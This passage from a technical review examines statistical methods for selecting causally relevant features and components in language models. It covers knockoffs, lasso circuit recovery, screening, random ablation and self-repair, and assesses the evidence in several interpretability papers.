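Knockoffs select neither of two duplicate features because they test whether a feature adds information once all the others are known, and each duplicate adds nothing once the other is known.

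### Prediction, description and editing

Whether identifying a group of correlated features is enough depends on how the result will be used. For prediction or monitoring, either of two near-duplicates will do as long as they continue to occur together. But the data don't support naming one of them as the causal feature.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that when the goal is description, correlated features should share credit for the signal they carry. They contrast this with selection, where leave-one-out scores treat shared information as redundant. In the running example at $r = 0.99$, leaving out the causal feature loses only 2% of the explained variance, and leaving out the proxy loses nothing. If the features are exact duplicates, both leave-one-out scores are zero. Their proposed score gives the causal feature 51% of the explained variance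 and the proxy 49%. This split reasonably describes which features carry the signal, but it gives almost no indication of which one the network uses.

Scores designed to remove redundant features don't identify which features to edit either. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ drives $X_2$, $X_2$ drives $X_3$, and $X_3$ drives the outcome. Their Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding features, are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. *MinShap* replaces the average with the minimum, which is zero for $X_1$ and $X_2$, so only $X_3$ remains. $X_3$ is enough for prediction, but selecting it alone leaves out $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose effects on the outcome are mediated by $X_3$. The method's guarantee also excludes exact cancellations, which can make the minimum zero for a feature whose effect they hide.

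Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour usually has to choose a component. Editing the proxy may do nothing, and editing the whole group may disrupt other behaviours that depend on its members. The group is still useful as a shortlist. If it contains two latents, a researcher can edit each in turn, which takes two extra runs per prompt. A shortlist is less useful when it contains several hundred latents that share a topic, especially if some act only in combination.

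## Observational selection tested on language models

In a simulation, researchers choose the true coefficients and can count how many a method recovers. Nobody knows the true coefficients in a language model, so studies that apply observational selection to one need another way to judge the result. Some use small networks with known circuits, some use labels on the text, and some have no ground truth.

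### Regressing later components on earlier ones

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use the lasso to recover whole circuits from recorded activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, averages each output over the tokens of a prompt, and regresses the activations at each location on those at all earlier locations:

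$$\hat A_\ell = \arg\min_{A}\; \|h_\ell - A^\top h_{<\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1 .$$

Here $h_\ell$ contains the activations at location $\ell$, and $h_{<\ell}$ contains everything recorded before it. Each nonzero coefficient is an edge in the circuit from an earlier component to a later one. The method does not screen candidates before the regression.

A correlation between two components doesn't show which one influences the other, so CircuitLasso takes the direction from the architecture. Earlier layers can influence later ones but not the reverse, and within a layer the attention block comes before the MLP block. The method fixes the coefficients of all backward edges at zero. It can still produce a spurious edge from an earlier component to a later one if both respond to the same unrecorded variable.

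Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known. They used its 16 main synthetic cases and one case based on indirect object identification. They compared the method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and EAP-ig, a more accurate variant. They measured error by structural Hamming distance (SHD), which here counts missed edges plus spurious ones. The last row of the table is a calculation from the sizes of the true circuits, and the averages over the 16 synthetic cases come from the published results for each case.

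| Method | SHD, all 17 cases | SHD, 16 synthetic cases | Missed edges per synthetic case | Spurious edges per synthetic case | Runtime per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | not given | not given | about 60 s |
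| Reporting no edges at all | | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | |

Yin and colleagues describe the result as greater efficiency with equal accuracy. The speed advantage is clear. The linear version's average error matched EAP-ig's on 12 of the 16 synthetic cases and was larger on the other four, by at most one edge.

Parity is also a weaker result than it seems, because neither method recovers the circuits well. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 edges in total, of which the linear version found about 43% and EAP-ig about 50%. Reporting no edges at all would have done at least as well as the linear version in five cases and at least as well as EAP-ig in three.

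The difference between the two SHD columns implies an error of about 16 edges on the indirect-object case for both linear CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, compared with about 12 for plain EAP. A single case is limited evidence, but this is the only one based on a circuit from a real language model.

The benchmark doesn't vary the correlation between components, so it can't show how many of the missed edges are due to correlation.

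### Why the regression is only a surrogate

Theorems guarantee that data alone determine a linear causal graph if the data include all common causes, the noise has a suitable distribution, and the relationships are linear. Yin and colleagues accept that these conditions hold only approximately at best in a transformer. The residual stream carries contributions that the regression leaves out. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so there is no random noise, and the residuals are just the error of the linear approximation. Attention, normalisation and the activation functions are all nonlinear.

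They therefore call the regression a surrogate for the network's computation and don't claim identifiability. The coefficients are meant to rank which components depend on which, and they warn against reading them as causal effects.

They defend this use by arguing that a real dependency will almost always produce a nonzero coefficient, while the penalty removes weak coefficients. But a nonzero coefficient doesn't always indicate a real dependency. A proxy for an unrecorded component can have a large coefficient, which the penalty won't remove. The lasso can also keep a proxy when every causal feature is on the list, as it did in the earlier three-feature example. On the synthetic cases, about a quarter of the edges that CircuitLasso reported were spurious.

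### Latents without a known circuit

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 small. The data were 8,551 sentences from CoLA, which linguists have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Each of the 12 layers has 32,768 latents. The method regresses each layer's latents on those of the layer before, so each pair of adjacent layers has about a billion possible edges. A final regression predicts the acceptability label from the last layer's latents.

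This last regression gives weak evidence about acceptability. With the best penalty, it classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With the heaviest penalty, which shrank the coefficients almost to nothing, test accuracy was 69.1%, about the same as calling every sentence acceptable. The best model was also not very sparse. About 14% of its coefficients (some 4,600 latents) were larger than 0.41 in absolute value, although the five largest were all above 10.

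The largest coefficient belongs to a latent for words ending in "-self". Tracing its edges backwards gives a plausible chain of "-self" latents from layer 8 to layer 12, but it also has an edge from a "hunger/thirst" latent at layer 11. Yin and colleagues consider this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence, as in one of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry." Averaging latents over tokens probably makes such edges more common, because it discards where in the sentence each concept occurred.

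They also flag an edge from an "eat food" latent to a later "hunger/thirst" latent as running against the causal direction, since people are hungry before they eat. This is weaker evidence of an error because the order of events in the world doesn't determine the order in which a network computes its latents.

The best evidence that the selected latents matter comes from an experiment in which Yin and colleagues ablated latents in GPT-2. They measured how well the circuit alone reproduced the classification (faithfulness) and how much of the classification remained without the circuit (completeness). Their circuits scored about as well as those from SHIFT, a method that selects latents by their estimated causal effects. This supports the selected set as a whole, but a set that mixes causal latents with harmless proxies could score similarly. A second test removed individual edges, but only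 from the linear surrogate, so it doesn't show whether those edges matter in GPT-2 itself.

Another experiment tested an extreme correlation in a task of predicting a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data every professor was male and every nurse female, while the test data had equal numbers of each combination of profession and gender. Yin and colleagues ranked latents by their lasso coefficients, had a person mark the ones related to gender, and set those to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 69.6% for a classifier trained without this step. Retraining the classifier on the remaining latents raised accuracy to 95.1%. SHIFT reached 72.8% before retraining and 94.2% after, and took about eight times as long.

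This result is useful for debiasing, but the lasso didn't separate gender from profession. It couldn't have, because the two concepts have identical labels in the training data. The person who read the latents supplied the missing information. The experiment zeroed the latents only in the classifier's inputs, so it didn't test what they do in the language model.

### Knockoffs after an activity filter

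Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The outcome was the sentiment, positive or negative, of 4,096 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too many for a stable estimate of their covariance matrix, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the largest average absolute activation. An $\ell_1$-penalised logistic regression on these latents and their 512 synthetic copies then selected 129 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

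The first step has no sure screening guarantee. A latent that fires on a share $f$ of the sentences with average strength $a$ has an average activation of $fa$, which doesn't depend on the outcome, so a large coefficient doesn't make a latent more likely to stay on the list. More data doesn't help, because each average converges to its true value as the sample grows, and a causal latent whose true value is below the cut-off is dropped with probability tending to one.

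Suppose a latent fires on 1% of sentences with a strength of 3, and all of those sentences are positive, while the rest are evenly split between positive and negative. Its average activation is 0.03, so an irrelevant latent that fires on two thirds of sentences with a strength of 1 ranks far above it by that measure. But the rare latent has a correlation of about 0.10 with the label. In a sample of 4,096 sentences, the strongest of 32,768 irrelevant latents would reach a correlation of only about 0.065 by chance, so an ordinary marginal screen would easily keep the rare latent.

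The results suggest that rare latents can matter. The latent with the third-highest knockoff score fired on only 5.2% of the inputs. It passed the filter because it fired strongly, averaging about 3.1 when active. If it had fired just as strongly but a tenth as often, its average activation across all inputs would have been about 0.016.

One advantage of the filter over a marginal screen is that it ignores the outcome, so it doesn't use up the evidence that the knockoff test needs.

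If its assumptions hold, the false discovery guarantee means that, on average, no more than 10% of the 129 selected latents should add nothing to the prediction of the label once the other 511 candidates are known. The guarantee doesn't cover the 32,256 latents that the filter removed. A selected latent that is a proxy for a removed one counts as a true discovery, because it adds information about the label that the other candidates lack.

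The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no task-relevant signal. A causal latent can fail to be selected because its knockoff copy is too similar to it, which is the usual problem with knockoffs under strong correlation. The paper also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, but knockoffs produce some negative scores from noise alone.

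The guarantee's assumptions are also doubtful. The copies must be statistically interchangeable with the originals, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution. A latent that is zero on 95% of sentences has a Gaussian copy that is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Finally, the label came from human readers, and Pythia never had to classify the reviews. The selected latents may be good predictors of sentiment, but the study gives no evidence that Pythia uses them.

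### Sure independence screening on token perplexities

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) cites Fan and Lv's theorem to justify its first step, but its candidates are tokens in a large collection of web text, not internal features. Each token's value is its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. The observations are 32 language models, and the outcome is their scores on one of 89 benchmarks. The aim is to find a small set of tokens whose perplexities predict scores on each benchmark, then compare these sets to see which benchmarks test similar abilities.

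The data contain about 16.9 million tokens. For each benchmark, the screen keeps the 1% of tokens with the highest rank correlation and the 1% with the lowest, about 338,000 in total. Forward regression then adds tokens until doing so no longer improves the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra variable. It typically stops at about 30 tokens. With 32 models, a regression on 30 tokens and an intercept can fit almost any set of scores, so a good fit is weak evidence that the selected tokens are the right ones.

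Predictions for models left out of the fit are more informative. On 27 reasoning and language tasks, their average error was 0.076, compared with 0.181 for predicting the mean. For two models held out completely, the errors were 0.068 and 0.072, although the fit included models closely related to both.

#### The conditions of the theorem

Wu and colleagues argue that the conditions for sure screening are plausible in their data. As evidence of sparsity, they cite the distribution of token correlations, most of which are near zero, with thin tails on both sides. But with only 32 observations, pure noise would produce a similar distribution. If every token were independent of the scores, about 2% would have correlations above 0.41 in absolute value, and the strongest would reach about 0.8.

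They also present the number of candidates as a point in favour, stating that its logarithm exceeds the number of models. Fan and Lv's theorem requires the logarithm to grow more slowly than the number of observations, so a logarithm that large would count against using it. The natural logarithm of 16.9 million is only 16.6, well below the 32 models, but a theorem about large samples gives little assurance with 32 observations.

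Spearman's rank correlation selected 99.5% of the same tokens as the paper's score, but this agreement isn't an independent check. The paper's score sums the difference in perplexity rank over all pairs of models, with the sign of each difference set by which model has the higher benchmark score. Without ties, this sum is a constant multiple of Spearman's correlation, so the two must select the same tokens.

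#### Is cancellation improbable?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when candidate tokens are correlated, a marginal screen can miss a token if others mask its effect. They argue that the effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, because benchmarks test specific abilities and many tokens are effectively independent. They add that a fully masked token is probably redundant or has only a very weak effect of its own, so missing it would do little harm.

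Perfect cancellation is improbable, but partial cancellation can also make the screen fail. Suppose a token would have a correlation of 0.6 with the benchmark scores, but correlated tokens cancel half of it. With 32 models and a cut-off of 0.41, the cancellation lowers the token's chance of passing the screen from 92% to 25% under a normal approximation. The real cut-off is probably higher, because many tokens are likely to correlate with general ability. Wu and colleagues note that weak models assign lower probability to nearly all text. A shared factor like this makes partial cancellation likely.

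A masked token is also not necessarily redundant or weak. In the earlier six-coefficient example, leaving out the hidden sixth feature loses 42% of the variance that all six explain together.

This does little to undermine the comparison of benchmarks. When Wu and colleagues replaced forward regression with the lasso, the new pattern of similarities between benchmarks correlated with the original at 0.76. Keeping 10% instead of 1% at each end gave a correlation of 0.98. The similarities can be stable even if the method doesn't select the right tokens, as long as it selects proxies that carry the same signal. Some selected tokens do look like proxies. For example, the word "evil" at the end of a passage about a raven as a literary symbol helps predict coding scores.

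### Training on correlated concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between concepts directly. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They then made two concept values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more or less often. They changed only the data used to train the autoencoders and probes, keeping the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, the same.

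Separation was measured as the correlation between each concept's true value and the latent that best matched it. Probes, which learn from the concept labels, did considerably better than autoencoders. The probes and one type of autoencoder held up fairly well until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5. Above that, most methods, including the probes, got worse. The exception was an autoencoder trained on contrasts between examples, which stayed stable until the correlation reached 1.

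The training objectives may explain the decline better than sampling error does, since they can favour mixing concepts and more data doesn't remove that mixing. Sampling error probably isn't the main reason, because the dataset is large enough to make up for the extra variance at a correlation of 0.9.

Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a probe kept improving it substantially until it had at least ten. A selection method that looks for one latent per concept would therefore miss most of that concept's latents.

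#### Separation and steering

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether different latents can be controlled independently. For each concept, they used gradients to choose the latent with the strongest estimated effect, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes at the final layer to measure how every concept changed. A latent's selectivity is its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts.

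Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model, autoencoder type and training correlation. At a selectivity of 0.3, the effects on other concepts add up to more than three times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine concept values, so a typical side effect would be roughly 40% as large as the intended one.

Selectivity was about as low at a training correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9, and the one clearly higher value (0.62) was at 0.9, so correlation in the training data was not the cause of the low selectivity. Even when an autoencoder is trained on almost uncorrelated concepts and its latents each respond to one concept, a researcher can still be unable to change one concept at a time. The size of the edit may be part of the reason, since Guo and colleagues found that first-order predictions were usually far off at five times the maximum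 activation.

The side effects were at least predictable, because steering two latents together changed a concept's log-odds by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every test. Mueller and colleagues call this disjointness and stress that it differs from independence. Two latents can act without interfering with each other and still both affect the same unrelated concept.

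### The missing experiment

None of these studies plants known causal features in a language model, varies the correlation between them, and runs a screen followed by a penalised regression. In a further study, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) planted features but had no outcome to explain. They trained autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 1,024 known directions, with 16 active at a time. All the autoencoder types worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated. When the directions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.9, TopK autoencoders at common sparsity levels left over 95% of their latents permanently inactive. A design that combines a ridge penalty with an adaptive lasso penalty reduced this to about 41%.

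This similarity is between directions, so it differs from $\rho_{jk}$, the correlation between firing patterns that affects a screen. The similarity matters earlier, when training determines which features get a working latent.

| Study | Candidates | First-step filter | Selector | Ground truth | Correlation varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, InterpBench | Attention and MLP outputs | None | Lasso | Known circuits | No |
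| Yin and colleagues, GPT-2 | 32,768 latents per layer | None | Lasso | None, but ablation tests | No |
| Enkhbayar | 32,768 latents | Average activation, top 512 | Knockoffs with penalised logistic regression | None | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 16.9 million token perplexities | Rank correlation, top and bottom 1% | Forward regression | None | No |
| Mueller and colleagues | Latents and neurons | None | Correlation for separation, gradients for steering | Concept labels | Yes, between concepts |
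| Chaudhry and colleagues | Latents trained on artificial data | None | None | Planted directions | Yes, between directions |

The InterpBench results come closest to testing the second step, since they compare a lasso with known circuits. But those circuits are tiny, and the candidates are the outputs of whole blocks, so the results provide little evidence about choosing a few latents from tens of thousands. For the first step, the only marginal screen in the table has no ground truth, so the number of relevant tokens it lost is unknown.

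The components for a direct test already exist. A researcher could train a transformer with a known circuit on sentences from a grammar like the one Mueller and colleagues used, raise the correlation between concepts in steps, and count how many causal features remain after the screen and then after the lasso. Without such a test, estimates of how often this two-step method fails at a given correlation depend on simulations with linear outcomes, which may understate the failure rate in a strongly nonlinear network.

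## Selecting features by intervention

Someone with access to a model's weights can change a candidate feature, run the model again and see how the output changes, rather than infer the feature's effect from correlations. A screen based on these interventions scores each candidate by its effect on the output and keeps those with the largest effects.

### One-at-a-time screens

Activation patching, the method behind the GPT-2 name circuit, copies one component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying from a corrupt run, whose prompt lacks the signal of interest, into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying from the clean run into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

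Single-component ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value, so it needs no second prompt. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also lists adding noise and using learned replacement values as options. Attribution patching estimates each component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. This gives approximate scores for every candidate in a few passes through the model, instead of a separate run for each component.

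All three methods remove the error that proxies cause in a marginal screen. If nothing later in the network depends on a latent, changing it doesn't affect the output, so it scores zero even if its correlation with the output is 0.99. In the earlier three-feature example, the proxy had the largest covariance with the outcome. If the network computes the outcome from the other two features, setting each feature to its mean produces a typical change in the outcome of 2 and 3 for those two and 0 for the proxy, which now ranks last. In the six-coefficient example, the hidden feature that the marginal screen ranked last now ranks first, with a typical change of 7.5.

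An ablation also credits a latent that acts only through a later one, which the regression in the mediation example left out.

### Redundant and cancelling components

In the earlier example of two redundant components, the model answers correctly whenever A or B is intact. Ablating either one alone has no effect, so a screen that ablates one component at a time drops both, however many prompts the researcher uses.

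Now suppose the researcher removes each component independently with probability 1/2. When A is intact, the answer is always correct. When A is missing, the answer is correct only if B is intact, which happens half the time. A and B therefore each have an average effect of $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, so this screen finds both.

Other arrangements of two components give different results. The table shows the effect of having one component rather than lacking it, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

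| The answer is correct if | Other component intact | Other component missing | Each missing half the time | Each missing 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is intact | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A and B are both intact | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both are intact or both are missing | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Ordinary ablation is a necessity test that removes one of two components while the other is intact, so it misses a redundant pair. A sufficiency test finds the pair by restoring one component to a run that lacks both. Random ablation averages the component's effects in these two conditions, weighted by how often the other component is intact or missing.

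In the last row, random ablation at one half finds neither component, while single ablation finds both. This could happen if the two components push the output in opposite directions and the answer goes wrong when only one of them is active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) mentions such a pair to explain why removing all the supposedly unimportant components together is too weak a test. The paper's stricter test requires any set of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output.

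Cancellation can also make a search that deletes components one by one stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The circuit combines their outputs by exclusive or, so the last two cancel and the result is $x_2$. Deleting any one component changes the result for some input, so the search keeps all three, even though the first alone computes the same function. The paper also gives algorithms that rule out removable subsets like the last two components, though its experiments are on vision models.

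### Why random ablation removes the correlation between columns

A regression on random ablations has one row per run of the model. Each column records whether one component was intact ($m_j = 1$) or ablated ($m_j = 0$), and the outcome is the model's score in that run. Because a separate coin flip decides each entry, the columns are independent even if the components' activations have a correlation of 0.99 on natural text.

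With probability 1/2 for each component, any function of the masks can be written as

$$f(m) = b_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\left(m_j - \tfrac12\right) + \text{terms in two or more components}.$$

For the redundant pair, this is

$$f = \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b - ab, \qquad a = m_A - \tfrac12,\quad b = m_B - \tfrac12 .$$

The product $ab$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and $b$, and the same holds for all the higher terms. The covariance of column $j$ with the outcome is therefore exactly $\beta_j/4$.

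This satisfies the conditions on screening and the lasso, because the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 and the sum in the irrepresentable condition is zero for every irrelevant component. No component with a nonzero $\beta_j$ can be hidden, and none with $\beta_j = 0$ can be a proxy. A component that matters only through interactions, as in the last row of the table, still has $\beta_j = 0$, so both steps will miss it.

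These statements hold for an unlimited number of runs, but in a finite sample the columns are correlated by chance. With 200 runs and 1,024 components, the strongest of the 523,776 pairwise correlations would be about a third. This is much weaker than the correlations between latents, and more runs do reduce it.

Compressed sensing theory suggests that if only $k$ of $N$ components matter and their effects add up, on the order of $k\log(N/k)$ runs are enough to recover them, which may be far fewer than $N$.

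### Random ablation in practice

The approach goes back to *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024). Its method, COAR, zeroes a random 5% or 10% of a network's components and records the correct class's output minus the highest output among the wrong classes. After many such runs, a linear regression gives each component a score for each input.

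They tested COAR's scores by using them to predict the results of new random ablations. On an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating each filter alone. COAR used 100,000 runs, over four times as many as the single ablations, but it still beat the other methods with only a fifth to a half of those runs. COAR had some advantage in this test because the new ablations came from the same distribution as those it was fitted to. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and interactions between filters probably account for part of that.

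In one experiment, they planted a cause by training a small classifier on images in which a blue square appeared on half of the airplanes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters chosen by COAR, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on these images to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. This shows that the filters matter jointly, though some of the 25 could be unnecessary.

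#### Attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied random ablation and the lasso to attention heads. Each run zeroes 1% to 5% of the heads and measures accuracy on about 100 questions. The lasso then ranks the heads, and the researchers ablate the top five together. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads and gets 78.5% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, the methods compare as follows:

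| Method | Runs | Change in GSM8K accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head, keep the worst loss, repeat five times | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Ablate each head once | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Random masks, then lasso | 200 | −39.5 |
| Balanced random masks, then lasso | 100 | −48.4 |

The balanced masks ablate every head about equally often. They gave an average loss of 40.6 points over several random seeds, so the result in the last row is somewhat better than average. Ablating five random heads caused an average loss of only 6 points, and ablating the heads that the lasso chose barely affected general language benchmarks.

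The full saving shown in the table applies only to someone who already knows a good setting. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three ablation rates and keeping the setting whose heads do the most damage when ablated. If no masks are reused, this search takes 1,800 runs, which is more than ablating every head once.

The method also selected heads unreliably. With 100 runs, it recovered on average a third of the top five heads found by single ablation, and with 300 runs about half. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads matter much, since ablating them alone causes a 35-point drop, and that the rest of the ranking is mostly noise.

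The design itself contributes to this. Random ablation removes the correlation that comes from the data, but with few runs, some heads can still be correlated by chance. In the setting chosen for GSM8K, each head is missing from about two of 100 runs. There are 4,950 ways to choose two runs, so if the assignment is otherwise random, about 106 pairs of heads are missing from exactly the same runs. Nearly one head in five belongs to such a pair. The two heads in a pair have identical columns, so the lasso's choice between them is arbitrary.

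#### The rate of ablation

Low ablation rates also make redundancy nearly impossible to detect. If each of 100 runs ablates a random 2% of heads, two given heads have a 96% chance of never being ablated together. If they are a redundant pair, ablating only one doesn't change the output, so both get an estimated effect of zero. If each run ablated half the heads, the two would be ablated together in about 25 runs.

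But a network with half its heads missing usually doesn't work. If a task needs 20 components and all must be intact, removing components at a rate of one half gives each an average effect of $2^{-19}$, or about two in a million. At a rate of 2%, the average effect is 0.68. Bair and colleagues found three heads in Llama 3.1 8B that damage several unrelated abilities when missing. At a rate of one half, only one run in eight would leave all three intact. Researchers have to choose between a rate high enough to reveal redundancy and one low enough for the model to still function.

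This conflict is weaker when the candidates are parts of the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that runs the model on versions of a prompt that keep each passage with probability 1/2, then fits a lasso to find which passages the model relied on. A prompt with about half its passages is still fairly ordinary text. The lasso predicts log-odds instead of probabilities, which makes additive effects more plausible, and it can use fewer runs than there are passages.

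Another remedy is to estimate the interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this for 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 random subsets. According to Bair and colleagues, it reconstructs the model's output more accurately than a lasso without interactions. Extending it to the whole model would take much more computation, because 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and all 1,024 form over half a million. Bair and colleagues gave *ProxySPEX* 500 runs on one group of three layers, and disabling the five heads it selected lowered the model's GSM8K score by 41.9 points. Disabling the heads selected by their own method, after 300 runs on the whole model, lowered it by 41.1 points. However, *ProxySPEX* had a tenth of the runs it was designed for, and the drop from disabling five heads is a poor test of how well a method estimates interactions.

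*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses an additive linear model to rank 1,152 heads from 200 masks that each remove about 5% of them. The paper calls the model a ranking heuristic and doesn't assume that heads act independently.

#### Unnatural activations

Shah and colleagues warn that ablating a component does not remove it from the network. Later layers still receive a value, possibly one they never received in training, and the regression predicts their response to that value. When many components are set to zero at once, the effects could reflect damage that would never occur on natural text.

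One partial check is to change the replacement value. When Bair and colleagues set their five heads to average values instead of zero, the GSM8K score fell by 36.3 points rather than 40.6, so the importance of those heads is not just an artefact of using zeros. The check covers only heads they had already selected, and is weaker evidence about the selection runs, in which dozens of heads were missing.

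### Self-repair

Both components of the redundant pair are always active, but a self-repair backup can be idle until the main component fails, which makes it hard to detect in the intact model. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, three heads called name movers write the correct name to the output, and earlier work documented eight backup heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these backups mask the effect of removing the name movers. In the intact model, the correct name leads by 2.57 logits, and removing all three name movers lowers that lead by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together has 1.9 times the effect of removing each group separately and adding the results.

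Their method starts from a set $P$ of components that the researcher already knows to matter. For every other component $u$, it compares two ablations:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{change from removing } u \text{ after } P) - \mathcal{E}(\text{change from removing } u \text{ alone}).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A component that has the same effect with and without $P$ scores zero. A backup component scores high because its effect grows when $P$ is removed. This resembles conditional screening in regression, except that the researcher removes the known components instead of adjusting for them.

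Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can always find backups, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical values on all three. They also prove that the change in a component's effect, before $\mathcal{E}$ reduces it to a magnitude, equals the sum of the component's interactions of every order with $P$. Two ablations per candidate therefore measure this sum without a separate experiment for every subset of $P$.

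They then tried to recover the eight backups from the 141 heads outside $P$. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a random backup above a random other head, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Information used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact model | 0.650 |
| Best gradient method | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | Ablated model | 0.758 |
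| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at similar depths. Removing the 16 closest matches instead gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The method succeeds partly because earlier researchers identified the backups in a similar way, by removing the name movers and looking for heads that changed. A score modelled on their procedure reaches 0.971, though computing it requires knowing which two names are competing. Other evidence is more independent. When Gong and colleagues froze the selected heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate, removing the name movers sharply reduced the margin. Across four other groups of mechanisms, the method's score was positively related to measured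 repair in 11 of 12 cases.

The method also needs a starting set, and single ablation may not provide one. In the symmetric pair, ablating either A or B alone has no effect, so the researcher has no reason to put either in $P$. A sufficiency test or random ablation at a high rate could find the first member, and co-ablation could then find the other.

#### Are the backups dormant?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair comes from components that always oppose the main one, rather than from components that switch on when it is removed. On their account, removing the main component also removes the signal they oppose, so their opposition fades and the output falls less than expected.

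They test this by varying the strength of the main component's signal instead of deleting it. Each prompt has a partner with the opposite answer. For example, a true statement is paired with a false version of it. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the component's activation unchanged, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the partner's value, and $\lambda = 0$ puts it halfway between the two.

Standard ablations therefore vary in strength across prompts. If a neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, setting it to zero is a full reversal ($\lambda = -1$) for the true statement but changes nothing for the false one. If the values are 5 and 3, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, far outside the natural range. A screen that uses a single ablation and averages over prompts combines the effects of these different strengths.

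Ahmad and colleagues predicted that the contribution of a later component $r$ would change in a straight line with the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means $r$ opposes the main signal. A component that switches on only when the signal is lost would instead give a flat line with a bend.

They studied true-or-false judgements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

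This is good evidence against a sharp switch in the components tested, but weaker support for a general account of self-repair. The 81 directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of opposing components among them is little evidence about the rest of the network. The straight line also holds only between $\lambda = -1$ and $1$, and many ordinary ablations fall outside that range.

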